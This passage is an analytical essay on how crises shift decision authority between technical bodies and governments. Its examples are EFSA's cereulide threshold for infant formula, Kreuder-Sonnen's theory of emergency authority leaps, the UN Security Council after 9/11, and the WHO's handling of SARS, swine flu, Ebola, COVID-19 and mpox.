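# How crises change who decides: technical bodies, governments and AI safety institutes

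## What decision authority is and how an emergency can move it

Decision authority is the power to settle a question on behalf of other people. States and international organisations divide it between experts and politicians. A technical body is an organisation whose authority rests mainly on expertise, such as the secretariat of the World Health Organization (WHO), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) or a nuclear regulator. Its political overseer is whoever appoints, funds, instructs or can overrule it, such as a minister, president, legislature or assembly of member states. An emergency can shift authority between the two within days, and the shift sometimes lasts after the emergency ends.

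Formal authority is a legal power to decide. A body has practical authority when others follow its advice although no law obliges them to. Economists draw much the same distinction inside organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define real authority as effective control over decisions. They trace it to information, and list urgency among the things that determine how much of it a subordinate has. A director who signs whatever a better-informed deputy proposes still has the formal right to decide, but the deputy has most of the real authority.

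An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Most of these institutes have no other powers, so nearly all their authority is practical.

### Five powers and a tin of infant formula

Decision authority in an emergency consists of five powers: to warn, to declare an emergency, to order measures, to end those measures, and to review afterwards what everyone did. One body may hold all five, or each may belong to a different body.

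Food contamination is an everyday example. By the start of February 2026, Nestlé had found cereulide, a toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*, in an oil used in infant formula and had recalled products. Food Safety Magazine (2026) reports that the oil came from a supplier in China and that Danone, Lactalis and others followed with precautionary recalls. All these recalls were voluntary. The European Union had no safety limit for cereulide, and FoodNavigator's *New safety thresholds for toxin disrupting infant formula sector* (2026) explains that regulators and manufacturers therefore could not judge when a low level was dangerous.

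The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asked EFSA for urgent advice. On 2 February EFSA published an acute reference dose, the most that an infant can safely take in over a short period, of 0.014 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 0.056 micrograms for a baby of four kilograms. According to the Austrian food agency's summary, AGES's *EFSA on cereulide in infants* (2026), EFSA's scientists took vomiting as the critical effect and added an extra safety factor because infants under 16 weeks metabolise substances differently from adults. France had settled on the same figure a week earlier (Harvey, *EU food-safety body sets ceiling for cereulide in infant formula*, 2026). EFSA also worked out which concentrations in formula would raise concern, but others decided whether a product came off the shelf.

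Nestlé used the power to warn. EFSA's threshold partly served as a declaration, because it marked the level at which a trace of cereulide becomes dangerous. The Commission and national authorities held the power to order a withdrawal and later to allow the product back on sale. EFSA and the EU's disease-control centre later concluded that exposure to the toxin through formula was low. That was a further assessment of the toxin, not a review, which would examine whether companies and authorities had acted soon enough.

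Food regulators divide this work into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment is the expert judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk management is the decision on what to do about it, which also weighs costs, law and public values. EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management* assigns assessment to the agency and management to the Commission, the member states' authorities and the European Parliament. EU law requires this separation, which EFSA explains in Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014) as a way to keep science distinct from politics. According to EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?*, risk managers consider the scientific opinion alongside economic and political factors.

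The line between scientific advice and decision-making is less clear than the definitions suggest. Adding an extra safety factor for young babies is both a scientific choice and a choice about how cautious to be. Once EFSA has produced a figure, a minister who leaves a product above it on sale will need a very good reason. EFSA cannot order a recall, but it has practical authority because its figure shapes most of what those who can order one are able to defend.

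### Why governments delegate, and what a crisis changes

Governments delegate work to such bodies first of all because ministers can't evaluate toxicology studies themselves. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, give further reasons for international organisations: a central body can react faster than many governments, and its apparent neutrality makes a quick decision easier to accept. But delegating also reduces governments' control over the outcome. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, while the superior loses some control.

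Governments may also hand decisions to experts to shift blame. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a debate among seven scholars, discusses why governments that were lending to indebted neighbours in the euro crisis supported the European Central Bank's offer to buy the debtors' bonds. One suggestion is that the offer passed some of the responsibility for an unpopular rescue to an apolitical institution.

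A crisis strengthens all of these motives. A parliament has no time to debate, so the decision tends to fall to whoever can make it quickly. Information is scarce, and few people have it. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, observes that opponents of an emergency measure often lack the facts to show that it goes too far, and that courts hesitate to strike down a measure that may turn out to be essential. Officials fear blame both for acting and for failing to act. The law may also have no rule for the event, as it had no limit for cereulide, and whoever fills that gap sets a precedent for the next crisis.

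The same pressures can empower a technical body or push it aside. In the debate that Heupel and colleagues published, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi argues that an emergency focuses attention on heads of government and moves decisions from ordinary procedure to summits, where each leader defends a national interest. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White grant in the same debate that the European migration crisis and the first months of COVID-19 did international institutions more harm than good.

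### Kreuder-Sonnen's theory

Kreuder-Sonnen gives the most developed account of how these shifts happen, at least for international organisations. Earlier scholars had mostly described such organisations as growing by mission creep, in which officials slowly widen their tasks and governments barely notice. Kreuder-Sonnen focuses on abrupt, public expansions of authority that the most powerful governments went along with, which he calls authority leaps.

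A leap occurs when an organisation expands its own discretion and justifies the expansion, openly or by implication, as necessary to meet a threat. The expansion can be horizontal, where the organisation takes on functions that belong to another organ, or vertical, where it cuts into the rights of the states or individuals it governs.

Kreuder-Sonnen's clearest example is the United Nations Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Less than three weeks later, without public debate, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to criminalise support for terrorists and to freeze their assets. The horizontal leap was from policing particular situations to writing general law for all states. The vertical leap was that the resolution imposed rules from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had signed and ratified, although joining a treaty had always been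 a state's own choice. The emergency made Council members reluctant to object. Colombia's deputy ambassador, whose country then had a seat on the Council, recalled, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

An international organisation's leap in authority during a crisis differs from a national state of emergency in two ways. First, most national constitutions contain rules for emergencies, while international organisations generally have none, so the leap tends to happen outside the law and the organisation has a strong incentive to deny that anything exceptional is happening. Second, an international organisation has no police and depends on its members' cooperation, so Kreuder-Sonnen treats at least tacit consent from the most powerful states as a necessary condition. Those states don't always direct the actions they consent to. The United States largely drafted Resolution 1373,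 but in the SARS epidemic of 2003 the WHO's secretariat seems to have acted on its own initiative while most of the powerful states looked on and benefited.

After the crisis passes, those who gained discretion and those who lost autonomy struggle over whether the new powers should remain. The result is a ratchet if the powers become permanent, and a rollback if the organisation has to give them up or accept limits on them. In the 2019 article, Kreuder-Sonnen expects ratchets to be more common, for three reasons. The states that consented to the new powers are usually those with the most influence over whether to reverse them. Reversal often needs unanimity or a large majority, so a few governments can block it. International law can also change through practice, so an act that looked like a breach may come to count as the new rule.

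Still, emergency powers are sometimes rolled back, and mechanical reasons don't explain this well. Kreuder-Sonnen offers another explanation in his book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, which he summarises in the E-International Relations essay *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*. He argues that defenders and critics of a new power both appeal to proportionality. Defenders say that the threat made the power necessary and that it worked. Critics say that it was unnecessary or ineffective, or that it restricted rights too much. The outcome depends less on the speaker's skill or rank than on whether circumstances make the argument believable. Claims of necessity are persuasive while people still feel that the crisis is severe, and claims of effectiveness need visible results. Complaints about restricted rights are most persuasive when the measure intrudes on individual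 rights that nearly everyone recognises.

The Security Council is a useful comparison because it gained two powers in the same crisis and later accepted limits on only one. It kept the power to legislate for all states, which it used again in 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and in 2014, on foreign fighters. Fear of terrorism was still high in 2004, and the measure affected only the rights of states. The Council's other new power was to blacklist suspected terrorists and impose severe sanctions on them, with no legal remedy. This power harmed individuals, and the dispute over it peaked between 2006 and 2012, when public alarm had faded. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down European measures that carried out the blacklist. Under pressure from this and later judgments, the Council accepted a series of limits. On Kreuder-Sonnen's reading,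 the WHO's record after SARS and after the swine flu of 2009 shows a similar split.

### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that emergency powers that become permanent also make the next emergency declaration more likely, which they call the emergency trap. An organisation first gains emergency powers by presenting a problem as a threat to survival. Once those powers are permanent, it faces fewer obstacles to calling the next problem an emergency. It also has more reason to do so, because its officials feel pressure to act and a declaration extends their reach. Their example is the WHO, which obtained lasting emergency powers after SARS and declared its first formal health emergency over swine flu, an outbreak that turned out to be rather mild. One organisation and two outbreaks are thin evidence of a general tendency, though the incentive is plausible.

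Their remedy, which bears directly on the five powers, is that whoever declares the emergency should not also choose the measures. For example, the secretariat could act only after a committee of member states had declared an emergency, within limits that the rules set in advance and subject to later review. This is an old idea in constitutional theory. Its obvious drawback is that involving a second decision-maker takes time, which is short in an emergency. It also does little about practical authority, because a body with no power to declare an emergency can still make a declaration hard to refuse by publishing an alarming enough assessment.

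### Do powerful states simply get what they want?

A sceptic could accept these facts and still reject the theory. If an expansion of emergency powers needs the consent of powerful states, and those states can then block its reversal, arguments about proportionality may have little effect. Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, a broadly admiring review of the book, asks whether extended emergency powers are just another instance of powerful states controlling international organisations.

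Kreuder-Sonnen replies by comparing two cases at the Security Council. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both the power to legislate and the power to blacklist. They kept the first but had to accept limits on the second, so he argues that the distribution of power among states cannot explain the difference. This is a strong answer for the blacklists but a weaker one for the power to legislate, where the strong states won and either theory fits. Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 article attributed that outcome mostly to institutional power and a favourable political context, with persuasion playing little part. Monika Heupel, in her part of the debate, adds that the Council did not punish states that deliberately ignored the 2004 resolution, so the objectors had little left to fight about. Power seems to explain a good deal about which leaps occur and which ones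 last, while arguments about proportionality seem to matter most in explaining how weaker parties sometimes win a rollback anyway.

Vabulas also complains that Kreuder-Sonnen says little in the book about crises in which an organisation should have stepped forward and didn't. He concedes something close to this in the article: he chose cases in which a leap had occurred, which strongly limits what they can show about when leaps occur. Vabulas further argues that a ratchet might just be a reform, since if the old procedures failed in an emergency, there may be good reason to keep the ones that worked.

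Jonathan White, a political theorist whose *Politics of Last Resort* deals with emergency rule in the EU, would answer that how a power is acquired matters. In Koenig-Archibugi's summary, White argues that emergency rule removes major decisions from public deliberation and favours narrow interests over those of the public. Koenig-Archibugi doubts that voters had so little say. He argues that the German government stayed fairly close to German opinion during the euro crisis. In a survey in early 2012, 61 per cent of Germans opposed bailout payments to over-indebted EU countries and 28 per cent supported them. He is troubled instead that each government answered only to its own voters. In the closing piece of the debate that Heupel and colleagues published, Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that agreement with opinion polls is a poor substitute for open procedure and a chance to organise opposition.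 They add that Greece was in effect under the emergency rule of foreign creditors, whatever German voters thought.

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an emergency measure can be legitimate while the threat lasts if it is proportionate to that threat, and he counts the WHO's conduct during SARS among the more defensible examples. In his view, proportionality cannot justify keeping the power afterwards, because a permanent transfer of authority needs some form of democratic approval of its own.

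## The WHO and SARS, 2003: power taken first and written into law afterwards

In the spring of 2003 the WHO's Secretariat, the permanent staff under its Director-General, led the international response to SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal form of pneumonia. It used powers that no rule had expressly given it. The WHO's member states had the authority to decide whether it should keep these powers, and within about two years they wrote most of them into a treaty.

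### The law in early 2003

The rules in force were WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969), a treaty on infectious disease in international traffic. They covered cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. According to WHO's history of the Regulations, a 1981 revision removed smallpox, leaving three diseases.

Under these Regulations, governments initiated almost every step. A government had 24 hours to notify the WHO by telegram or telex after its health ministry learned of a first case of a listed disease, and another 24 to name the infected area. The WHO Secretariat then informed other health ministries. It could investigate an outbreak only with the consent of the government concerned. That government also announced when the area was free of infection, which for cholera, plague and smallpox had to be at least twice the incubation period after the last case.

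The affected state held the power to warn and, in effect, to declare and end an emergency. Other states chose their own measures against arrivals, within the limits set by the Regulations, and had to tell the WHO about them. The closest thing to a review was the WHO's annual report on how the Regulations were working.

In practice, governments often failed to report outbreaks, which Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen attribute to fear for their prestige and trade. Since the WHO could issue recommendations only after a state had reported, a government could block them by staying silent. From the mid-1990s the Secretariat tried to change this. It proposed replacing the list with a general category, the "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), and unofficially began using outbreak reports from professional networks on the internet. The negotiations moved slowly, partly because nobody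 could specify in advance how to respond to an unknown disease.

### From the global alert to the advice against Toronto

The WHO Secretariat gave its chronology of the outbreak in *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a report to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all member states. According to the report, the Chinese health ministry informed the WHO on 11 February of 305 cases and five deaths in Guangdong province. Three days later the WHO learned that the first known cases dated from 16 November, and that the outbreak was supposedly coming under control. China had not reported the outbreak for nearly three months, but the 1969 Regulations did not require it to, because the disease was not on their list. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the WHO soon knew of the outbreak from non-state sources anyway, despite Chinese denials.

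A physician who had treated SARS patients in Guangdong then travelled to Hong Kong while ill, and investigators later traced outbreaks there and in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto to contact with him in a Hong Kong hotel. By 11 March at least 43 hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong had symptoms. On 12 March the WHO issued a global alert recommending that hospitals isolate such patients and report them to national authorities.

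On 15 March, with more than 150 cases reported, the WHO named the disease SARS and issued emergency travel recommendations. In them, it told health authorities, doctors and travellers that SARS was spreading along air routes. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General, called it a "worldwide health threat". On 27 March the WHO recommended that airports screen passengers leaving affected areas.

WHO's next step was much more intrusive. On 2 April it advised travellers to consider postponing all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. It extended the advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto on 23 April, and to more Chinese regions in May. It based the advice on the size of an outbreak, the recent pattern of local transmission and whether travellers were carrying the disease abroad. WHO planned to reassess the advice as the epidemic developed and called it a "temporary recommendation",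 a term that later entered the treaty.

China revised its Guangdong figures in late March and began daily reports in April. The WHO recorded 29 cases and four deaths in Beijing at the start of that month and more than 100 new cases a day towards the end. The rise alone is not enough to tell how much came from new infections and how much from better disclosure. The WHO also broke with its custom of not criticising members in public by reproaching the Chinese government for suppressing information. But it advised against travel to Beijing after reviewing new figures that the government itself had supplied, so disclosure had drawbacks for China too.

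Canada, which hadn't concealed an outbreak, objected to the economic damage. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen write that governments in Canada and the other places under advice protested publicly while working to meet the WHO's epidemiological criteria so that it would lift the warnings. Canada had some reason to question the timing, since according to the Secretariat's own report, the Toronto outbreak showed signs of peaking in the last week of April, days after the advice. But the report also lists Toronto among the places where the disease had spread beyond hospitals, which was the risk the advice addressed.

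The WHO soon dropped its advice against travel to Toronto. By 23 May, the *Summary of WHO measures related to international travel* (2003) listed only Beijing, four other regions of northern China and Taiwan as still under travel advice. The WHO also withdrew its advice on Hong Kong and Guangdong that day, according to Leather International's *WHO lifts Hong Kong travel advice*.

In June the WHO cleared four more Chinese regions. UN News (2003) reported that an area could come off the separate list of places with recent local transmission after it had no new isolated cases for more than twice the maximum incubation period, or over 20 days. The 1969 Regulations had used much the same rule of thumb, but now the Secretariat announced the result instead of the affected government.

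The Moodie Davitt Report's *SARS virus*, a trade-press chronology, lists 8,454 reported cases and 792 deaths as of 13 June. The epidemic was fading by then, with ten new probable cases in the previous 24 hours.

### Which steps had a legal basis

Collecting data, running laboratory networks and advising hospitals were ordinary work for the WHO. Its authority to issue the global alert is less clear. SARS fell outside the 1969 Regulations, although one clause required the WHO to share information from its surveillance programme with health ministries "when appropriate". That clause might cover an alert between governments, but it doesn't cover telling the public to stay away from a city.

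The Secretariat had only the WHO's founding treaty, its Constitution, as a legal basis for its actions in 2003. *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) finds an implicit basis there, because the Constitution makes the WHO the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work" and gives it the task of advancing work against epidemics. Lawyers call this an implied power, meaning one that an organisation needs to do its job although no text spells it out. But the Constitution also provides for emergency aid "upon the request or acceptance of Governments", and it is doubtful how far governments had requested or accepted what the WHO did.

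Scholars disagree about how serious the breach was. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's survey of the debate, some see a narrow transgression, others see a major case of an agency escaping its members' control, and still others argue that the purposes of the WHO's Constitution may have justified the whole response. The implied-powers argument seems fairly good for the alert and much weaker for the travel advice. An organisation can coordinate the fight against an epidemic without advising the public to avoid a member state's largest city, and Canada had plainly not asked for that advice.

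### What the Assembly endorsed in May 2003

The Assembly met in Geneva in May, during the epidemic, and had to vote on a resolution about revising the Regulations. Successive drafts of the resolution, all with the same title, show what SARS changed.

The first dates from 24 January, seven weeks before the global alert. In WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), the Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's business, asked the Director-General to finish the technical work, keep members informed and convene a working group of governments, but it proposed no new powers.

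On 16 May the Director-General suggested additions to *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). Under her version, the WHO would have taken unofficial reports into account, validated them and, after informing the government concerned, alerted the world to a serious threat. It would also have sent teams to conduct studies on the spot after informing the government, whereas the 1969 Regulations had required the government's consent.

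The member states accepted most of this and softened the rest. The text they adopted on 28 May, *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), kept the use of unofficial reports but required alerts to follow "criteria and procedures jointly developed with Member States". The WHO was to collaborate with national authorities in conducting on-the-spot studies, a much weaker power than informing them and going ahead.

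The Assembly also weakened the Secretariat's draft of a second resolution, on SARS itself. The draft had asked states to acknowledge an international public health emergency and "implement fully" all of the WHO's recommendations, and had praised the Secretariat's own advice to travellers. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), the adopted text, omits both the request and the praise. The Assembly thanked the WHO for its "crucial role" and urged states to report promptly and to apply its guidelines, including those on travel. But it told the Director-General to classify affected areas in "close interactive consultation" with the states concerned, and to minimise misunderstanding and economic harm. That wording seems to reflect the complaints made that spring.

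In its press statement, *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), the WHO described the outcome as a resolution that "confirms and underlines" its authority to verify outbreaks from unofficial sources. The word "confirms" implies that the WHO already had this authority, which fits Kreuder-Sonnen's observation that international organisations prefer to deny that they have done anything exceptional. The Assembly had in fact passed a set of requests to the Director-General, and a binding rule still needed a treaty.

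### How the 2005 Regulations work

The Assembly adopted that treaty, the International Health Regulations (2005), on 23 May 2005, and it entered into force in 2007. Khor (2005), in *WHA adopts landmark International Health Regulations*, reports that Lee Jong-wook, Brundtland's successor, told journalists the 1969 rules it replaced were out of date.

The 2005 International Health Regulations replaced the list of notifiable diseases with a duty to report any event that may amount to an international emergency, whatever the disease. An annex gives states a procedure for judging whether an event qualifies. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, though it must first seek verification from the state where the event is reportedly happening. A government can still refuse to confirm an outbreak, but its refusal no longer prevents the WHO from acting. Heath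 (2016) notes in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* that the WHO may declare an emergency even without an official report from the affected state.

The Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must first consult the affected state and consider several kinds of information, but none of it is binding, and he or she can declare a PHEIC over that state's objection.

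An Emergency Committee advises on whether an emergency exists, when it has ended and what to recommend. The Director-General picks its members from a standing roster of experts and must consider their views. Under Article 49 the Director-General "shall make the final determination", so the committee can neither declare an emergency nor block one.

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue at least one temporary recommendation, which may concern travel, quarantine, vaccination, customs or refusing entry to people from a certain region. The Director-General must first consider the affected state's views, the committee's advice, scientific principles and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. In 2003 the WHO promised to keep its advice under review, but no rule set an end date.

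States can still ignore a temporary recommendation, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They can also impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends. Article 43 then requires them to notify the WHO and give a public health reason, but it does little else to constrain them.

The treaty therefore leaves one official to declare the emergency, choose the advisers, recommend the measures and end them. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen object to that concentration of power. Heath has a different worry. He argues that whether an event justifies extraordinary power is fundamentally a political question, because any criteria leave room for interpretation. Yet the states gave that decision to a secretariat in which nearly half of the professional staff were medical specialists and very few were lawyers, economists or social scientists. Such a body has to defend a political judgement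 as if it were a scientific one, and critics can attack that judgement on political or scientific grounds.

Review is the weakest of the five powers in this case. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal point out that the WHO's immunity has defeated attempts to sue it in national courts. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and can give only an advisory opinion about an organisation. A Toronto hotel that lost guests because of a mistaken warning would have nowhere to claim compensation, and the Canadian government would have little more recourse.

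### Why states accepted it

The simplest explanation is that the WHO's response appeared to work. SARS killed fewer than 1,000 people, although the Secretariat estimated at the time that it killed 14 to 15 per cent of those who caught it and more than half of patients over 65. The Secretariat called the recommendations of 15 March a turning point in its report to the Assembly. Places with cases before that date had the largest outbreaks. After it, every country with imported cases, except for provinces in China, prevented further spread or kept it very low.

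The Secretariat is judging its own work here with a before-and-after comparison. Other things changed in those weeks, such as hospitals isolating patients, and SARS was not especially contagious to begin with. The comparison concerns the March warnings, which told doctors what to look for. It provides no evidence that the April advice against travel to Hong Kong or Toronto prevented any infections, though that advice was the most disputed step and had the weakest legal basis. The travel advice seems to have gained credit from the success of the whole response.

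States also needed the WHO's information. The WHO coordinated a network of 11 laboratories that identified the virus within a month, and epidemiologists compared findings in daily teleconferences. A health ministry in Europe or Africa could hardly have found out on its own what was happening in Guangdong. Aghion and Tirole describe this kind of authority, which is based on information. Governments that had relied on the WHO's information in April had little reason to deny the organization its sources in May.

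China's delay in reporting SARS had damaged other countries' trade and tourism as well as their health. Viet Nam, which reported early and asked for help, became the first country to stop local transmission, on 28 April. The old Regulations had given governments a reason to hide outbreaks, since an unreported outbreak brought no restrictions. Once the WHO could use unofficial reports, a government that hid an outbreak risked being found out as well as having to deal with the disease. Governments still have some reason to stay silent, because an honest report can lead to a travel warning, as Beijing found. But most could expect to be affected by other countries' epidemics far more often than to be the source of one, so they stood to gain from letting the WHO use unofficial reports.

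Governments could agree easily because the WHO's advice was not binding, and a minister could tell parliament that sovereignty was intact. Heath argues that this understates the power, because much of its effect does not depend on governments. Travellers cancel trips and consumers lose confidence whether or not any state adopts the advice. Toronto's experience had made that clear, so states must have known it in 2005. Presumably they minded a cost to a few places at a time less than a binding duty on all of them.

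The WHO Secretariat had developed the ideas for the new Regulations well before SARS, but during the crisis it put them into practice before anyone had authorised it to. Member states then found it easier to regulate these powers than to take them back. One could object that SARS only hastened a reform already under way. The revision had been running since 1995, and the first full draft went out for international review just as the epidemic became known. Fidler and Gostin, two scholars of health law whom Heath cites, describe the response itself as a "roll-out" of the planned changes. The January resolution did not mention new powers, but it was mostly procedural, so the omission is weak evidence against their account. Still, eight years of talks had produced no agreement, and two years after SARS there was a treaty.

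## The WHO from swine flu to the 2024 amendments: blame, limits and new powers

The Director-General declared the first PHEIC less than two years after the new Regulations took effect, and seven more followed by the end of 2025. The legal text barely changed for most of that time, but critics first said that the WHO had overreacted to swine flu in 2009 and then that it had reacted too late to Ebola in 2014. After COVID-19, some governments wanted to give the WHO more power, and the United States left the organization.

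### Swine flu, 2009: the charge of overreaction

In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a PHEIC on 25 April and announced a pandemic on 11 June. She declared the PHEIC under the treaty, but the pandemic announcement was based on a six-step alert scale in the WHO's own influenza guidance. The top step, phase 6, was based on how widely a virus had spread, regardless of how many people it killed.

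Phase 6 had no force under the Regulations, but it cost some governments a great deal of money. Several European countries had signed advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when the WHO announced phase 6. Because these contracts depended on a technical classification, a WHO official could trigger purchases that she had no legal power to order.

The virus turned out to be mild for most people who caught it, and governments were left with vaccine that few wanted. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen set out the case against the WHO in *The WHO’s new emergency powers* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014). The Emergency Committee met in secret, and the WHO withheld its members' names until the emergency ended. Journalists later found that many members had close ties to the pharmaceutical industry, which profited from the declaration. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also write that the Secretariat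 "played fast and loose" with the criteria for the alert phases so that a fairly mild virus would qualify for the highest phase.

In June 2010, the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published the best-known investigation, which mainly concerned the WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic planning. It reported that experts who had helped to write that guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians with no authority over the WHO, ran its own inquiry that year and found grave shortcomings in how the WHO had made its decisions.

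In 2011 the WHO's own review, led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the secrecy about the Emergency Committee's membership, the lack of a consistent measure of severity and the needlessly complicated alert phases. The WHO had withheld the members' names to protect them from outside pressure. That worry was reasonable, but the secrecy left the WHO unable to answer the charge of bias when it was doing the most damage.

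It is less clear that the WHO overreacted than critics assumed in 2010. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, which seemed few compared with an ordinary flu season. A later estimate led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put first-year deaths at between 150,000 and 575,000, about four in five of them among people younger than 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people. Chan also had to decide in the first weeks, when early reports from Mexico suggested a much deadlier disease. The WHO did less well afterwards, when it kept the top alert in place and was slow to explain that "pandemic" did not mean "severe".

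Kreuder-Sonnen's E-International Relations essay describes the backlash as a rollback that led to several restrictions on the WHO's authority. These restrictions were modest. The WHO began to name committee members and publish their relevant interests, and in 2013 it replaced the six phases with a simpler scale and encouraged governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments. The Director-General kept the power to make declarations but could no longer exercise it in private.

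The episode fits his proportionality theory fairly well, since by 2010 few people felt threatened and there was little visible benefit. Blame-shifting probably also explains part of it. European ministers had signed the vaccine contracts, so a scandal about the WHO was convenient for those who had to explain the unused doses to voters.

### Ebola, 2014: the charge of delay

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to the WHO in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

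Two weeks after the declaration, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in the Völkerrechtsblog post that the WHO was performing well, at least compared with earlier outbreaks. They were asking about procedure, and had good grounds for their answer. The WHO had published the committee members' names with the committee's recommendations and explained how it chose the members. It had convened an ethics panel on whether doctors should use untested drugs, and disclosed that one panellist had a relationship with drug companies. In his later E-International Relations essay, Kreuder-Sonnen called the same response a "fiasco" and contrasted it with the assertive handling of SARS. Both judgements can be right, because the WHO had fixed the faults that critics found in 2009, but the more transparent committee met months too late.

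A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reviewed the response in 2015 at the WHO's request and found the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials had discussed a declaration in June 2014 but hesitated, partly because it might anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The Regulations did not require Chan to defer to those governments. The swine flu scandal may have made the WHO timid, but budget cuts and deference to member states would have slowed it anyway.

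The delay fits poorly with Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's idea of an emergency trap, in which a body with permanent emergency powers declares emergencies too readily. So does the WHO's response to the next large Ebola outbreak, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Between October 2018 and June 2019 the Emergency Committee met three times and each time advised against a declaration. The WHO declared a PHEIC in July 2019, after more than 1,600 deaths. The theory leaves out a strong incentive not to declare emergencies. Governments dislike declarations about their own countries, and WHO staff need those governments' cooperation to work in the affected areas.

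Because of its delay in 2014, the WHO also temporarily lost its leading role in the Ebola response. In September the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, and the UN Secretary-General set up a separate emergency mission to run the response. To help the WHO act sooner, member states created a contingency fund in 2015 with a target of US$100 million, which the Fineberg committee had recommended in 2011. In 2016 they approved a Health Emergencies Programme with staff and a chain of command for field work. These reforms did not change the WHO's legal powers.

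### COVID-19: the declaration and the advice on travel

Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened an Emergency Committee on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Its members split roughly in half, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which he made the same day. At that point, 18 countries outside China had fewer than 100 known cases between them.

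In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January 2020. The WHO had set up the panel at the Assembly's request, under two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. The panel was harsher about what came afterwards. Most governments waited through February to see what would happen, even though the WHO had already issued the highest alert available under the treaty. A declaration eight days earlier might have changed little when so few governments acted on it. Many took more notice on 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time.

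The advice on travel had even less effect. On 30 January the WHO recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. Within days the United States barred most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, and by early April the World Tourism Organization found that 96 per cent of the world's destinations had travel restrictions. The WHO could not penalise governments that went further than it advised without good health reasons.

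Travellers had heeded the WHO's warning about Toronto in 2003, but in 2020 governments closed borders that it had advised them to keep open. The WHO seems to have much more influence when it raises an alarm than when it offers reassurance. A minister risks being blamed for deaths by ignoring a warning, but can defend measures stricter than the WHO recommends as prudent. Some closures may also have been justified, such as New Zealand's, which helped keep the virus out for long periods.

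### Mpox, 2022: a declaration against the committee's majority

In 2022 mpox, a viral disease long present in parts of Africa, spread quickly through Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in June. It met again on 21 July and could not agree, with nine members opposed to a declaration and six in favour. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. By then, 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths.

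No Director-General had done this before, but it was clearly legal, since the committee only advises. Members who opposed the declaration thought the disease was not severe enough and worried about stigma. Tedros gave more weight to its rapid spread by routes that scientists did not yet understand well. The fifteen specialists had the same data but disagreed about how much risk justified an alarm, which is the kind of judgement that Heath called political.

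As with swine flu, the WHO had declared an emergency over a disease that killed few of the people who caught it. Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, and this time no inquiry followed. The declaration had not triggered large vaccine contracts, the WHO had not called for border closures, and the committee's split was public. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a declaration provokes a backlash when it burdens governments, and that openness about disagreement does little harm.

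### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, the member states negotiated amendments to the Regulations alongside a separate treaty on pandemics. They adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024.

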